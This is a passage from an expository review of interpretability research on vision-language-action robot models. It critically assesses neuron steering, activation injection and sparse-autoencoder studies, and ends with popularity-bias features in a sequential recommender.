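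The tokens of π0-FAST, the other model that Häon and colleagues studied, are even harder to read. They come from *FAST* (2025), which describes a second of motion as a sum of waves, as a JPEG file describes a picture, and merges common combinations of wave strengths into single tokens. A second of shirt folding takes 53 tokens instead of 700. The first tokens set the overall path and later ones add detail. According to *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), inserting tokens for the overall path redirected a robot much more effectively than inserting tokens for detail.

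### Word labels after robot training

Häon and colleagues compared the robot model π0-FAST with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They drew ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers in each model and listed the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its 30 tokens had something in common. The pattern could be semantic, as in a layer-15 vector of π0-FAST that promotes "tough", "strength" and "strong", or non-semantic, such as a shared spelling or a list of action tokens. Both kinds were about as common in π0-FAST as in PaliGemma.

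A sample of 180 vectors per model is enough to rule out a wholesale loss of meaning but too small for precise figures, since a share near one half would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Häon and colleagues compared overall rates, and similar overall rates don't show that individual neurons kept their meanings.

Häon and colleagues' best-known figure is that robot training rewired fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons. It appears only in the introduction, without a definition of "rewired". The closest measurement is the share of action tokens among each value vector's top 100 tokens. In both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, this share was at least a few percent in every layer and highest in the last. Action tokens make up 0.8% of OpenVLA's 32,000-token vocabulary, so they appear in these lists more often than chance would predict. The researchers concluded that the models compute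 movements from the earliest layers onward.

The measurement does not fully support that conclusion, because a token's score is the product $e_w \cdot v_i$ and robot training changes both parts. The output vector of an overwritten token can shift towards an old value vector even if the neuron does not change. Labels are also least reliable in the lower layers, as Geva and colleagues found on text. Directly comparing the value vectors from before and after training would be a better way to count the neurons that changed.

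In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) avoided the sampling problem by checking every value vector in the layers they examined. They studied DualVLN, a navigation model built on Qwen2.5-VL that outputs arrow symbols for directions. After navigation training, many value vectors still had "forward", "left" or "right" among their top 20 tokens, but arrows had become more common, particularly in the last layers.

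Further training also leaves the words largely unchanged. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version its developers had trained further on one robot. Nearly all the largest changes in the top tokens involved action tokens. The 200 most common tokens in that robot's instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent among the top tokens.

A neuron's word label could survive robot training either because the robot model still uses the neuron's old meaning or because nothing in the training pushed the neuron to change. Only an intervention can distinguish these explanations.

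### Fast and slow in simulation

The intervention overrides the activations of a chosen set of neurons $S$ with a constant $\alpha$. This changes the output of the feed-forward block by

$$\Delta u = \sum_{i \in S} (\alpha - m_i)\, v_i$$

If $\alpha$ is 10 and a neuron's normal activation would be 0.5, the block adds an extra 9.5 times its value vector.

For the first test, Häon and colleagues hand-picked "fast" and "slow" clusters of 10 or 20 neurons and tried values of $\alpha$ from 2 to 20. OpenVLA carried out ten long tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household jobs such as putting a mug in a microwave, with ten runs per task for each setting. The gripper's displacement was on average 27.73% larger with the fast clusters than with the slow ones, and in some settings it was 148.54% larger.

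These figures compare the fast and slow clusters with each other, so they don't show that the fast clusters made the robot faster than normal. The slow clusters could account for the whole difference. The effect sizes (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) ranged from 1.419, which is very large, to −0.091, a tiny effect in the wrong direction.

All ten matched comparisons had p-values below 0.001, which is surprising for an effect as small as 0.091. With about 100 runs in each group, such an effect would normally be hard to distinguish from noise unless the paired runs were almost identical. The tests may have counted individual time steps rather than runs as samples, and time steps aren't independent of one another.

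A second test compared neurons from different parts of the model. A clustering algorithm picked neurons for "up" from the first half of the layers, the second half, or all of them. The average displacement was 0.007 for clusters from the first half, 0.086 for those from the second half and 0.098 for those from the whole model. The last two figures are probably similar because the clusters contain similar neurons. In the published example of a whole-model cluster, nine of the ten neurons are in the second half.

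It is also unclear whether the arm went up. Häon and colleagues report movement along the y-axis, but *DiMaS* (Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues, 2026) measures height in the same simulator along the z-axis.

### A toy penguin and a real arm

The physical tests used π0-FAST and a UR5, an industrial robot arm. The model had never controlled this arm, so Häon and colleagues first trained it on their own recordings. In 75 recordings, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, with equal numbers of low, medium and high paths. In another 120, it put a toy seal on a blue or white plate at a slow, medium or fast speed. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model learned these motions without labels for them.

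For each concept, the researchers chose the six neurons whose top ten tokens contained the most keywords, and set $\alpha$ to 10. They compared four conditions over ten runs: steering the chosen neurons, no steering, steering six random neurons, and adding the keywords to the instruction.

Steering the "low" neurons gave the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" neurons gave the smallest movements per step. Steering the "high", "fast" or random neurons gave results close to those without steering. Changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering.

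In the speed test, the steered model only proposed movements. At each step, every version of the model calculated an action, but the arm carried out only the unsteered version's. This let the versions be compared in identical situations, but it can't show that a steered robot would move slowly through a whole task and still finish it. In the height test, each version did control the arm.

Häon and colleagues suggest that "high" and "fast" had no effect because the model already treated its normal movements as high and fast. That is possible, but the recordings were evenly split, so it's unclear why the model's normal behaviour would be at one extreme. Lowering and slowing may be easier to cause, for example because many kinds of disturbance weaken a movement. The results with random neurons are evidence against this, but each task had only one random set, and those six neurons may have had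 little influence on anything. Neurons with clear labels unrelated to motion, such as the one in π0-FAST that promotes Spanish first names, would be a stricter control.

The comparison with instructions also gave steering an advantage. Every penguin recording came with the words "place penguin in basket", so further training did not teach the model to respond to differences in wording. The altered instructions were oddly worded too, for example "slow safe place seal on blue plate".

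Three of the six neurons in the "slow" cluster promote "safe" instead of "slow", and two of the six in the "fast" cluster promote "risk". One "slow" neuron also has four action tokens among its top ten tokens, and one "fast" neuron has two. Forcing these two neurons on raises the probability of particular action tokens directly, regardless of how the model uses the concepts "slow" and "fast". Repeating the test without them would show how much of the effect depends on the words.

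### Adjusting the neurons during a task

A constant push can spoil a task. If the arm has to lift a mug and then slide it into a microwave, an upward push helps at first but then drives the mug into the top of the microwave. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* with CTRL-STEER, which recalculates $\alpha$ as the robot moves. They chose ten OpenVLA neurons by their word labels and removed ambiguous ones by hand.

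Their simpler version is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. Let $e_t$ be the gap between the target height and the current height, in metres, at step $t$. The controller sets

$$\alpha_t = 4.0\,e_t + 0.5\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} e_\tau + 1.0\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 20. If the gripper has been 0.5 m too low for four steps in a row, $\alpha$ is 2.0 + 1.0 + 0 = 3.0. The more elaborate version is a small network that sets a separate value for each neuron. Babu and colleagues trained one for every task by reinforcement learning, with rewards both for height or speed and for finishing the task.

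The table compares the trained controller with a fixed $\alpha$ of 20 on four sets of LIBERO tasks. It gives the gripper's average height in metres and speed in centimetres per second:

| Tasks | Height, unsteered | Height, fixed | Height, trained | Speed, unsteered | Speed, fixed | Speed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.804 | 11.3 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 1.056 | 1.041 | 1.062 | 14.0 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
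| Object | 0.212 | 0.203 | 0.211 | 14.2 | 10.2 | 14.1 |
| Spatial | 1.068 | 1.058 | 1.072 | 17.5 | 11.9 | 17.6 |
| Average task success | 71.4% | 27.4% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 1.9% | 76.1% |

The trained controller preserved task success but barely changed the movements. The PID controller likewise kept success at 71% to 72.5% without noticeably raising the average height. Strong fixed steering for height lowered the average height on all four sets and made most runs fail.

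Babu and colleagues argue that averages hide the effect, because the gripper spends much of its time near the table or still. They prefer to add up height above a threshold over the whole run. But a longer run can score higher without the arm rising any further. With X-VLA, a different robot model, fixed steering raised this score from 162 to 627 while the average height fell from 1.041 to 1.020 m. Even on the preferred measures, the trained controller's changes on LIBERO were small compared with the variation between runs.

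The results were better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another collection, BridgeData V2. There the trained controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and task success from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering reached 25.2 cm/s but succeeded only 14.9% of the time.

The word labels may have contributed little to these gains. The researchers searched for neurons using six direction words, including both "up" and "down", but the PID controller gives all ten neurons the same $\alpha$. The trained controller can give them different values, but because it is rewarded for finishing the task, it might learn to use any ten neurons. Training it on ten random neurons would test this.

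A small student replication, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models in Simulation* by Roychowdhury, Pagdanganan and colleagues, also found that fixed steering disrupts tasks. With "fast" neurons in one layer of OpenVLA forced on, the robot succeeded in 1 of 108 runs. In the run they describe, the gripper sped up, overshot and kept bumping into the bowl it was meant to pick up. The unsteered model succeeded in all three comparison runs, but three runs are too few to estimate precisely how much steering lowered the success rate.

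### A text autoencoder inside a robot model

Another way to reuse findings from text is to borrow a sparse autoencoder trained on a text model. Khan, Boskov and colleagues did this with Magma, a robot model whose backbone is LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, in their 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*. They took an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on layer 25 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and inserted it at the same layer of Magma without further training.

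They collected pairs of robot scenes that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, and averaged the difference in the autoencoder's features between the two scenes. While the robot worked, they converted its internal state into features, added a multiple of this average difference, and converted the result back. On one simulated task, putting a carrot on a plate, the gripper then stayed open longer. Feature 4909 was among the most important, but steering it also changed many other features.

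This is weak evidence because the paper reports neither the number of runs nor a comparison with random directions. The autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction also disturbs the model's state. Passing the state through the autoencoder without steering would separate the effect of that disturbance from the effect of steering.

The study also supports a narrower kind of transfer than the word-label experiments do. Khan and colleagues found their direction by comparing robot scenes, and used the text-trained autoencoder only to express that direction in terms of its features. To show that a meaning had carried over from text, they would need to find a feature that responds to written descriptions of opening things and steer the gripper with it.

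### Whether the robot needs these neurons

Together, the interventions give reasonable evidence that some neurons chosen by their word labels can influence a robot's movements in the expected direction. The physical height test is the clearest case. But all of these experiments force neurons on, which leaves open whether the robot normally relies on them. A more informative experiment would record whether the "slow" neurons are more active when the unsteered arm moves slowly, then set them to zero and check whether the arm can still move slowly. Researchers would also need to ablate the same neurons in PaliGemma and check whether it becomes worse at describing slow movement, because the only evidence for their role in text so far is a list of words.

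Choosing neurons by hand adds another uncertainty, because a different researcher might pick a different cluster and get a different result. Häon and colleagues also warn that similar labels can cover different behaviour, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". They found that a value vector's meaning can change between models, between tasks and over time, so a vector for "up" in one setting may do something else in another. A cluster that works on one robot would therefore need retesting after any further training.

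The method also fits newer robot models less well. Many of these have no action tokens and generate motion with a separate module that refines random noise into a smooth movement, so word-labelled neurons in the backbone can affect the motion only through that module. In DualVLN, which has such a module, Makowski and colleagues forced the neurons for "forward" up and those for "turn" down. Forward moves rose by 3.2% and left turns fell by 19.3%, but right turns fell by only 0.8%. Favouring "left" over "right" raised left turns by 7.8% and lowered right turns by 3.0%. All these changes were in the expected direction, but they come from only five episodes.

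Khayatan and colleagues had less success with standard steering methods in two other models of this type. Adding a fixed direction to the internal state often failed to change speed or height, and attempts to raise a quantity often moved it the same way as attempts to lower it. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, managed to steer one of the same models, π0.5, by adding only as large a push as was needed at each step. Both groups learned their directions from robot data, so neither result depends on neurons having word labels.

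## What robot models compute that word labels miss

A robot's gripper has to reach a particular place, and no word in a text model's vocabulary stands for a point 30 cm in front of the robot and 12 cm to its left. Some researchers therefore start from movements instead of words when they study robot models. In the largest such study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) ran more than 420,000 trials with five vision-language-action models and ACT, a robot model that takes no language input. They wanted to know why models that do well on a benchmark often fail once an object has moved by a few centimetres. One model could reliably put a can of soup in a basket, but dropped the can on the floor when the basket was 5 cm further left.

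### Replaying one task during another

Their main method, activation injection, extends activation patching from a single output to a whole trial. The robot first completes task A while the researchers record the residual stream at chosen layers. It then starts task B, and at every step $t$ they overwrite the current values with the recorded ones:

$$r_t^{(\ell)}(B) \leftarrow r_t^{(\ell)}(A)$$

In π0.5, they did this in the action expert, a separate 18-layer module that reads the backbone's internal state and computes the next 50 movements. They replaced the output of its last two layers (16 and 17, counting from 0).

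To judge which task the robot was following, they compared its action $a_t$ with the actions from normal runs of both tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

If the injected action has a similarity of 0.9 with task A's and 0.3 with task B's, $\Delta_t$ is 0.6, and the injection has overridden task B. The main results leave out near-ties, where $\Delta_t$ is between −0.05 and 0.05:

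| Model | Episodes | Override, ties left out | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The rates with ties for X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 come from a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity, and from fewer episodes (2,907 and 180, respectively). For GR00T N1.5, injection usually works or almost never does, depending on the measure used.

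Differences in method also explain part of the gap between π0.5 and SmolVLA. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the backbone, which were separate experiments. In SmolVLA, the researchers could replace only the output of the feed-forward block, so the rest of the residual stream still carried task B. Injection changed nothing in ACT, so that model can't serve as a comparison.

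### An arm that returns to an empty spot

Grant and colleagues repeated the test on a real UR10e arm with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks, including putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they gave the arm the toy instruction but injected activations from the block task, it stacked the blocks in all 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 trials. It always reached for the toy first, but sometimes failed to grip the soft material. When they injected random vectors of the same length instead, the arm did the other task in 1 of 48 trials.

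They then moved the object for the injected task 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the gripper went to the old position. It closed on nothing or picked up whatever was there, and when two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them in the wrong order. The researchers concluded that the model stores "coordinate-bound motor programs", which are paths tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

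The injection results don't support a conclusion that strong. Layer 17 is the last layer of the expert, so overwriting it almost completely determines the motor commands. The expert computes each movement by refining random noise, and when the researchers also reused the noise from the recording, the simulated output matched the recorded action exactly. They reused the noise on the real arm too, so the injected robot was in effect replaying its earlier commands, which lead to the object's old position wherever the object is now. Without injection, the same model reached for the object in its new place.

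So the test shows that the last layers of π0.5's expert contain a path rather than a task description that could be adapted to a new scene. It doesn't show that the model ignores the scene when it computes the path. Injecting only into the expert's early layers, while the later layers process the new images, would give more evidence about that.

Trials without injection give better evidence that π0.5 depends on position. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut its success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. In their own trials, π0.5 failed one task in 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of the layouts in the two neighbouring sets of 25. It seems to have learned particular positions and to have trouble between them.

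### Thousands of neurons labelled with motion verbs

The same study includes the largest count so far of word labels in a robot model. The researchers compared the feed-forward weights of PaliGemma, π0.5's backbone, with groups of words, and counted the neurons that matched each group. Each layer has 16,384 neurons:

| Word group | Layer 0 | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion verbs ("pick", "push") | 4,231 (25.8%) | 6,606 (40.3%) |
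| Gripper state | 998 (6.1%) | 2,989 (18.2%) |
| Objects | 3,660 (22.3%) | 2,907 (17.7%) |
| Directions | not reported | 2,223 (13.6%) |
| Spatial relations | 1,655 (10.1%) | 1,151 (7.0%) |

They read the shift from objects to motion as the model moving from perception to choosing actions. But the five shares in layer 17 add up to 97%, which suggests that the method gives nearly every neuron a label, however weak the match. A similar count in OpenVLA-OFT links 7,245 of the 11,008 neurons in the last layer to "in" and 6,727 to "on", so at least 2,964 have both labels. Without the same count for random vectors, it's hard to tell how many of these matches are meaningful. When Geva and colleagues tested labels on text, people found concepts in random vectors too.

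A more basic problem with the 40.3% is that the 6,606 neurons in layer 17 labelled with motion verbs cannot affect the robot's movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that π0.5 discards the final output of its backbone. The action expert reads only the keys and values that each backbone layer computes for attention, and a layer's feed-forward neurons produce their output after that step. Layer 17 is the last backbone layer, so no later layer can carry its neurons' output to the action expert.

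This doesn't apply to OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which Häon and colleagues steered using word labels, because the backbone itself outputs the action tokens in those models. But it shows that a neuron's label can look relevant even where the neuron can't affect the robot's actions.

Ablation also gives little evidence that a feature's label predicts its effect on behaviour. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on all five models, looked for features linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl", and removed them one at a time. The removals had no effect on success in 92% of cases for OpenVLA-OFT, 82% for X-VLA, 59% for GR00T N1.5, 54% for π0.5 and 28% for SmolVLA.

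The 92% and the 40.3% come from different models and different units, so they don't show that 92% of the motion-verb neurons do nothing. The concept features were also named after the tasks in which they were active, not from the vocabulary. The researchers explain the 92% by redundancy. If several features carry "bowl", removing one leaves the others. Ablating the features in groups would test this explanation.

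Both results show that researchers can't tell from a unit's name, wherever the name comes from, whether the robot depends on that unit. Vocabulary labels have a further problem. A label lists the words that a value vector would promote if the model wrote its final state out as text. In OpenVLA-OFT, a separate network turns the final state into continuous movements instead, so the label describes an output that the model no longer produces. One comparison in π0.5 also supports this. Removing features chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%, while removing features chosen because they tracked the motor output lowered it by 14 points.

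Jin and colleagues tested vocabulary labels by repeating the method of Häon and colleagues on a real arm. Their version of π0.5 had learned to approach red or yellow poker-style chips on request. They gave it the neutral instruction "Approach the chips" and steered it along six value vectors labelled with words like "crimson" or six labelled with words like "golden". Over ten trials per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors, while naming the colour in the instruction had a clearer effect. Ten trials are too few to rule out a small effect. Still, steering by labels worked for height in π0-FAST but not for colour in π0.5, which is a reason to test the method on each new robot model before relying on it.

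### Where the instruction enters

The language side of these models also affects what they do. In a separate experiment, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length, in a scene with several possible goals. With the filler, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 trials. They computed a fixed vector by subtracting the model's internal state with the filler from its state with the real instruction. Adding this vector to the instruction's tokens at layer 2 of the backbone raised the number of successes to 113, compared with 139 for the real instruction and 6 for a random vector. Similar edits worked in all five models except OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert.

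The useful layers in π0.5 were 2 and 5, while a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had found nothing. Jin and colleagues got a matching result by damaging the model instead of repairing it. Removing 16 random autoencoder features at layer 0 of the backbone cut success on one set of tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%, but the same removal at layer 16 left it at 96.0%. The two groups used different methods, and their results together are good evidence that the expert takes up the instruction early. This is a problem for word labels, which on text are least reliable in the early layers.

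*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) adds a third model, MolmoAct2, in which the representation of a goal changes form as it passes through the layers. Researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table and asked the model for one of them. They could redirect its predicted reach to the other object by editing the noun's token at layer 3, the image tokens at layer 7 or, at layer 23, the token from which the model reads out its action. The edits reproduced between 79% and almost 100% of the effect of swapping the whole activations. At layer 23, editing a single feature that encoded a location was enough.

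How much the instruction matters also depends on the scene. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on ten tasks that share one scene, but only from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the objects give more of a hint. On the second set, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time without an instruction, and SmolVLA 0.0%. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Yet a simple classifier could recover the kind of instruction from each model's late layers with over 99% accuracy, so the models evidently keep information that they often don't use.

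Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked at which words matter inside the action expert. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations in five ways, from swapping in a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. For each layer, they estimated the effect on $P$, here the error between the model's predicted movement and the demonstrated one. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both π0.5 and a newer GR00T model, N1.7. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T N1.7 it mattered about as much as a synonym.

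This partly conflicts with the full trials, in which the wrong object name cut GR00T N1.5's success from 97% to 0% on the tasks that share a scene. Both the models and the tests differ. A moment from the middle of a demonstration shows the arm already moving toward the right object, so the images make up for a wrong noun better than they do at the start of a trial. The result for directions is also limited, because the demonstrations cover only ten tasks and the reversal applies only to instructions that contain a direction word.

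Wulff and Cangelosi first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of swapping values from the slope, and then checked selected layers with activation patching, which actually swaps them. The two methods agreed closely in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions at several of π0.5's layers, attribution patching estimated an effect close to zero where activation patching measured a large one. A ranking of π0.5's layers or neurons by attribution patching would therefore need to be checked throughout with activation patching.

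### Why averaging over action tokens fails

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders sometimes average activations over many tokens to save computation. Averaging may lose little when the question is whether a text is about law, but in π0.5's action expert, each of the 50 tokens stands for one moment of the coming movement. When Grant and colleagues averaged the 50 vectors, passed the average through an autoencoder and wrote the result back to every position, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With an autoencoder that handled each token separately, it was 81.3%.

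Suppose the gripper should stay open for 25 steps and then close for 25. After averaging, all 50 tokens carry the same half-closed mixture, so they no longer show when the gripper should close. The autoencoder reconstructed more than 95% of the variation in its input, but this score didn't reflect the loss because the input had already been averaged.

The damage varied by model:

| Model | Success, unmodified | Each token separately | Averaged |
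|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Success also depends on how the reconstruction goes back into the model. Keeping the original activations and adding only the intended change preserves the differences between tokens. In single tests, this raised the success rate with averaged features from 0% to 73.3% in OpenVLA-OFT and from 3.3% to 100% in X-VLA. The 3.3% is far below X-VLA's average of 80.4% in the table, so results must vary a good deal between settings. The researchers have no such result for π0.5.

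Even an autoencoder that treats tokens separately can make a model with discrete action tokens fail. In the original OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues found an autoencoder at layer 16 that explained 99.9% of the variation but reduced success from 68.0% to zero. A small error moves a command into the neighbouring bin, and each wrong movement changes what the robot sees next. The failed runs typically ended with the arm nearly still and the scene no longer changing. A high reconstruction score is a reasonable first check for text, but an autoencoder for a robot model has to be checked by whether the robot can still do the task.

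### Features tied to moments in a movement

If words are a poor guide, one needs another way to decide which features are worth testing. Jin and colleagues use events in the robot's behaviour:

1. They reduce each recorded path to the fewest points that straight lines can join without straying far from it. This leaves about four to seven moments per run, such as the end of an approach or the start of a lift.
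2. They group similar moments from different runs of a task, using the camera images, the state of the arm and how far the run has progressed.
3. They score each feature by how sharply its activation changes around these moments.

For the third step, they compare the activation $z$ in a short window around the event time $t$ with a template $q$ that rises, falls or peaks at the event:

$$s = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta} q(\delta)\, z_{t+\delta}\Big)$$

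In a simplified window of six steps, a rising template is (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1). A feature that jumps from 0 to 2 at the event scores 6, and one that is always at 2 scores 0. The method therefore filters out features that are always active, which have been a problem for activation scores since the BERT experiment.

The table shows average success after setting one selected feature to zero:

| Place | Unmodified | Chosen by events | Chosen by average activation near events | Random |
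|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the events clearly help find features that matter. In π0.5's backbone, no single feature matters much, and in its action expert almost any strongly active feature is essential, so the choice of method makes no difference there.

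However, the features are not specific to the events or tasks used to select them. Suppressing features chosen on one task lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 17.8 points on that task and 17.3 on another. In π0.5's action expert, the corresponding drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share, such as reaching and gripping.

A stricter control weakens the case for the autoencoder too. Jin and colleagues reduced the selected feature to 60% of its value and compared this with equally large changes in other directions. In the last layer of π0.5's expert, reducing the feature lowered success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Changing an ordinary principal component, a direction along which activations vary a lot, lowered it to 79.5%, and a change in a random direction lowered it to 89.0%. In OpenVLA, none of these milder changes had a clear effect. Much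 of the damage from ablating a feature in π0.5 may therefore come from the size of the disturbance.

Amplifying features could change how the robot moved without making it fail. Multiplying one feature in π0.5's expert by 1.5 made the arm lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it still completed all 20 trials. A second feature added 6.1 cm on another task, though the researchers had picked it at random and not for any link to words or events. In a later test under an unrelated instruction, amplifying a different lift feature did not make the arm lift the bowl higher, so the feature could adjust a movement in progress but not start one.

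### Positions, distances and angles

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts from quantities that a robot needs. The researchers moved the arm or an object in a simulator, recorded how the activations of the model MolmoBot changed, and examined the shape the values traced. The gripper's position took up three dimensions of the backbone's state, as expected for a point in space. In houses it had not been fitted on, a linear readout of those dimensions explained 92% of the variation in the gripper's position and 75% of the variation in the target object's position. The backbone gets no joint readings, so it must compute these positions from the images.

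MolmoBot represents distance to the target along two nearly perpendicular directions. One covers distances from 15 to 70 cm, for the approach, and the other covers the last 15 cm, for the grasp. Erasing either one left the other intact. π0.5 and MolmoAct2 showed the same structure on recordings of real robots.

These results seem to conflict with the idea of a model that only replays stored paths, because MolmoBot tracks where the target currently is. Both can be true, since information that a researcher can read out of a model may not influence what it does. Grant and colleagues place the fault in π0.5 after perception, in the pathway that produces the action.

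A quantity spread over three dimensions is also a poor fit for any method that gives each concept one direction, whether that is a value vector or a standard autoencoder feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tests features made of three numbers each. Redirecting a reach through the image tokens took about 20 of these features (61 numbers in total), compared with 36 ordinary features of one number each. However, the ordinary features reproduced 97.3% of the effect, and the three-number features reproduced 84.6%. The amount of training data may matter as much as the new design. The researchers trained on 52 million activations, and they criticise earlier robot autoencoders, including those of Grant and colleagues and Jin and colleagues, for using far too few.

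In the most useful result for steering, the MolmoBot researchers edited the action expert's state so that the wrist seemed to have turned by 40°, and the model turned it the other way, by about a third of a degree per degree of the edit. When they held the edit in place, the wrist ended up rotated the opposite way by at least the full amount of the edit. The edit had changed the model's estimate of where the wrist was, and the model corrected for the apparent error. Edits to the gripper, however, which the researchers found by working backwards from the motor command, opened or closed it as intended.

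This might explain some puzzling results from steering by words. When Babu and colleagues forced "up" neurons on at a fixed strength, the gripper's average height fell on all four sets of tasks. If some of those neurons help represent that the gripper is high, rather than that it should rise, a model that corrects its position would lower it. The word "up" fits both readings, and nobody has tested this explanation on word-labelled neurons.

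## User histories and brain recordings, where there are no words to read

Robot models of this kind contain a backbone trained on text, so researchers can ask what a neuron did before robot training. Many recommender systems and brain decoders, however, have never processed text. A simple film recommender receives a list of item numbers, such as 412 followed by 87, and predicts the next number. Its units had no earlier role in text, so only the attribution method can transfer. It also has no vocabulary of words for labelling its units, so their meaning has to be inferred from other evidence.

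Many larger models of user behaviour also take in text, such as product descriptions, along with prices and pictures, according to *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026). The clearest tests therefore use recommenders that learn only from which users chose which items.

### Invented users with popular or obscure tastes

Recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) looked for the units responsible for this bias in SASRec, a small transformer that predicts a user's next choice from up to 50 earlier ones. They trained it separately on films, beers and restaurants.

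The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the 64 numbers in SASRec's final representation of a user. They scored the autoencoder's features, which the paper calls neurons, rather than SASRec's 512 feed-forward neurons. The autoencoder had between 2,048 and 8,192 features, depending on the settings, and at most 56 could be active at once.

To find the features for popularity, the researchers invented hundreds of thousands of users. Half of them had chosen 50 random items from the most popular 10%, and the other half 50 random items from the least popular 10%. For each feature $j$, they compared its average activation $\mu$ in the two groups, relative to its spread $\sigma$:

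$$d_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{popular}} - \mu_j^{\text{obscure}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{j,\text{popular}}^2 + \sigma_{j,\text{obscure}}^2\right)}}$$

If a feature averages 1.2 for popular tastes and 0.4 for obscure ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both groups, $d$ is 2. PopSteer then lowers features with a high positive $d$ and raises features with a strongly negative $d$ while the model serves real users. Each change is proportional to $d$. At a strength of 3, the feature with the largest $d$ moves by 3 of its standard deviations, and a feature with half that $d$ moves by 1.5.

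All the invented users have histories of the same length, so a feature can't score highly just because it responds to long histories. But the two groups differ in more than popularity. The obscure items appeared rarely in SASRec's training data, so it has probably learned little about them, and popular films may come mostly from certain genres or years. A feature with a high $d$ could be responding to any of these differences.

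A small check on real users supports the popularity reading. In each dataset, the ten users who most activated the feature with the highest $d$ had chosen a larger share of popular items than the median user. The ten who most activated the feature with the most negative $d$ had chosen a smaller share than the median user.

### What steering does to fairness and accuracy

The researchers measured fairness in two ways. Coverage is the share of all items that appear in at least five users' recommendations. The Gini index is 0 if the model recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 if a few items take nearly all the places. They compared PopSteer with two controls: adding random noise to the same features, and making PopSteer's changes to randomly chosen features. These are the results when they changed only features with a $d$ beyond 1 in either direction:

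| Items | Coverage, PopSteer | Coverage, noise | Coverage, random features | Gini, PopSteer | Gini, noise | Gini, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 56.5% | 47.4% | 47.9% | 0.670 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Beers | 29.4% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 0.791 | 0.868 | 0.844 |
| Restaurants | 35.9% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 0.814 | 0.827 | 0.827 |

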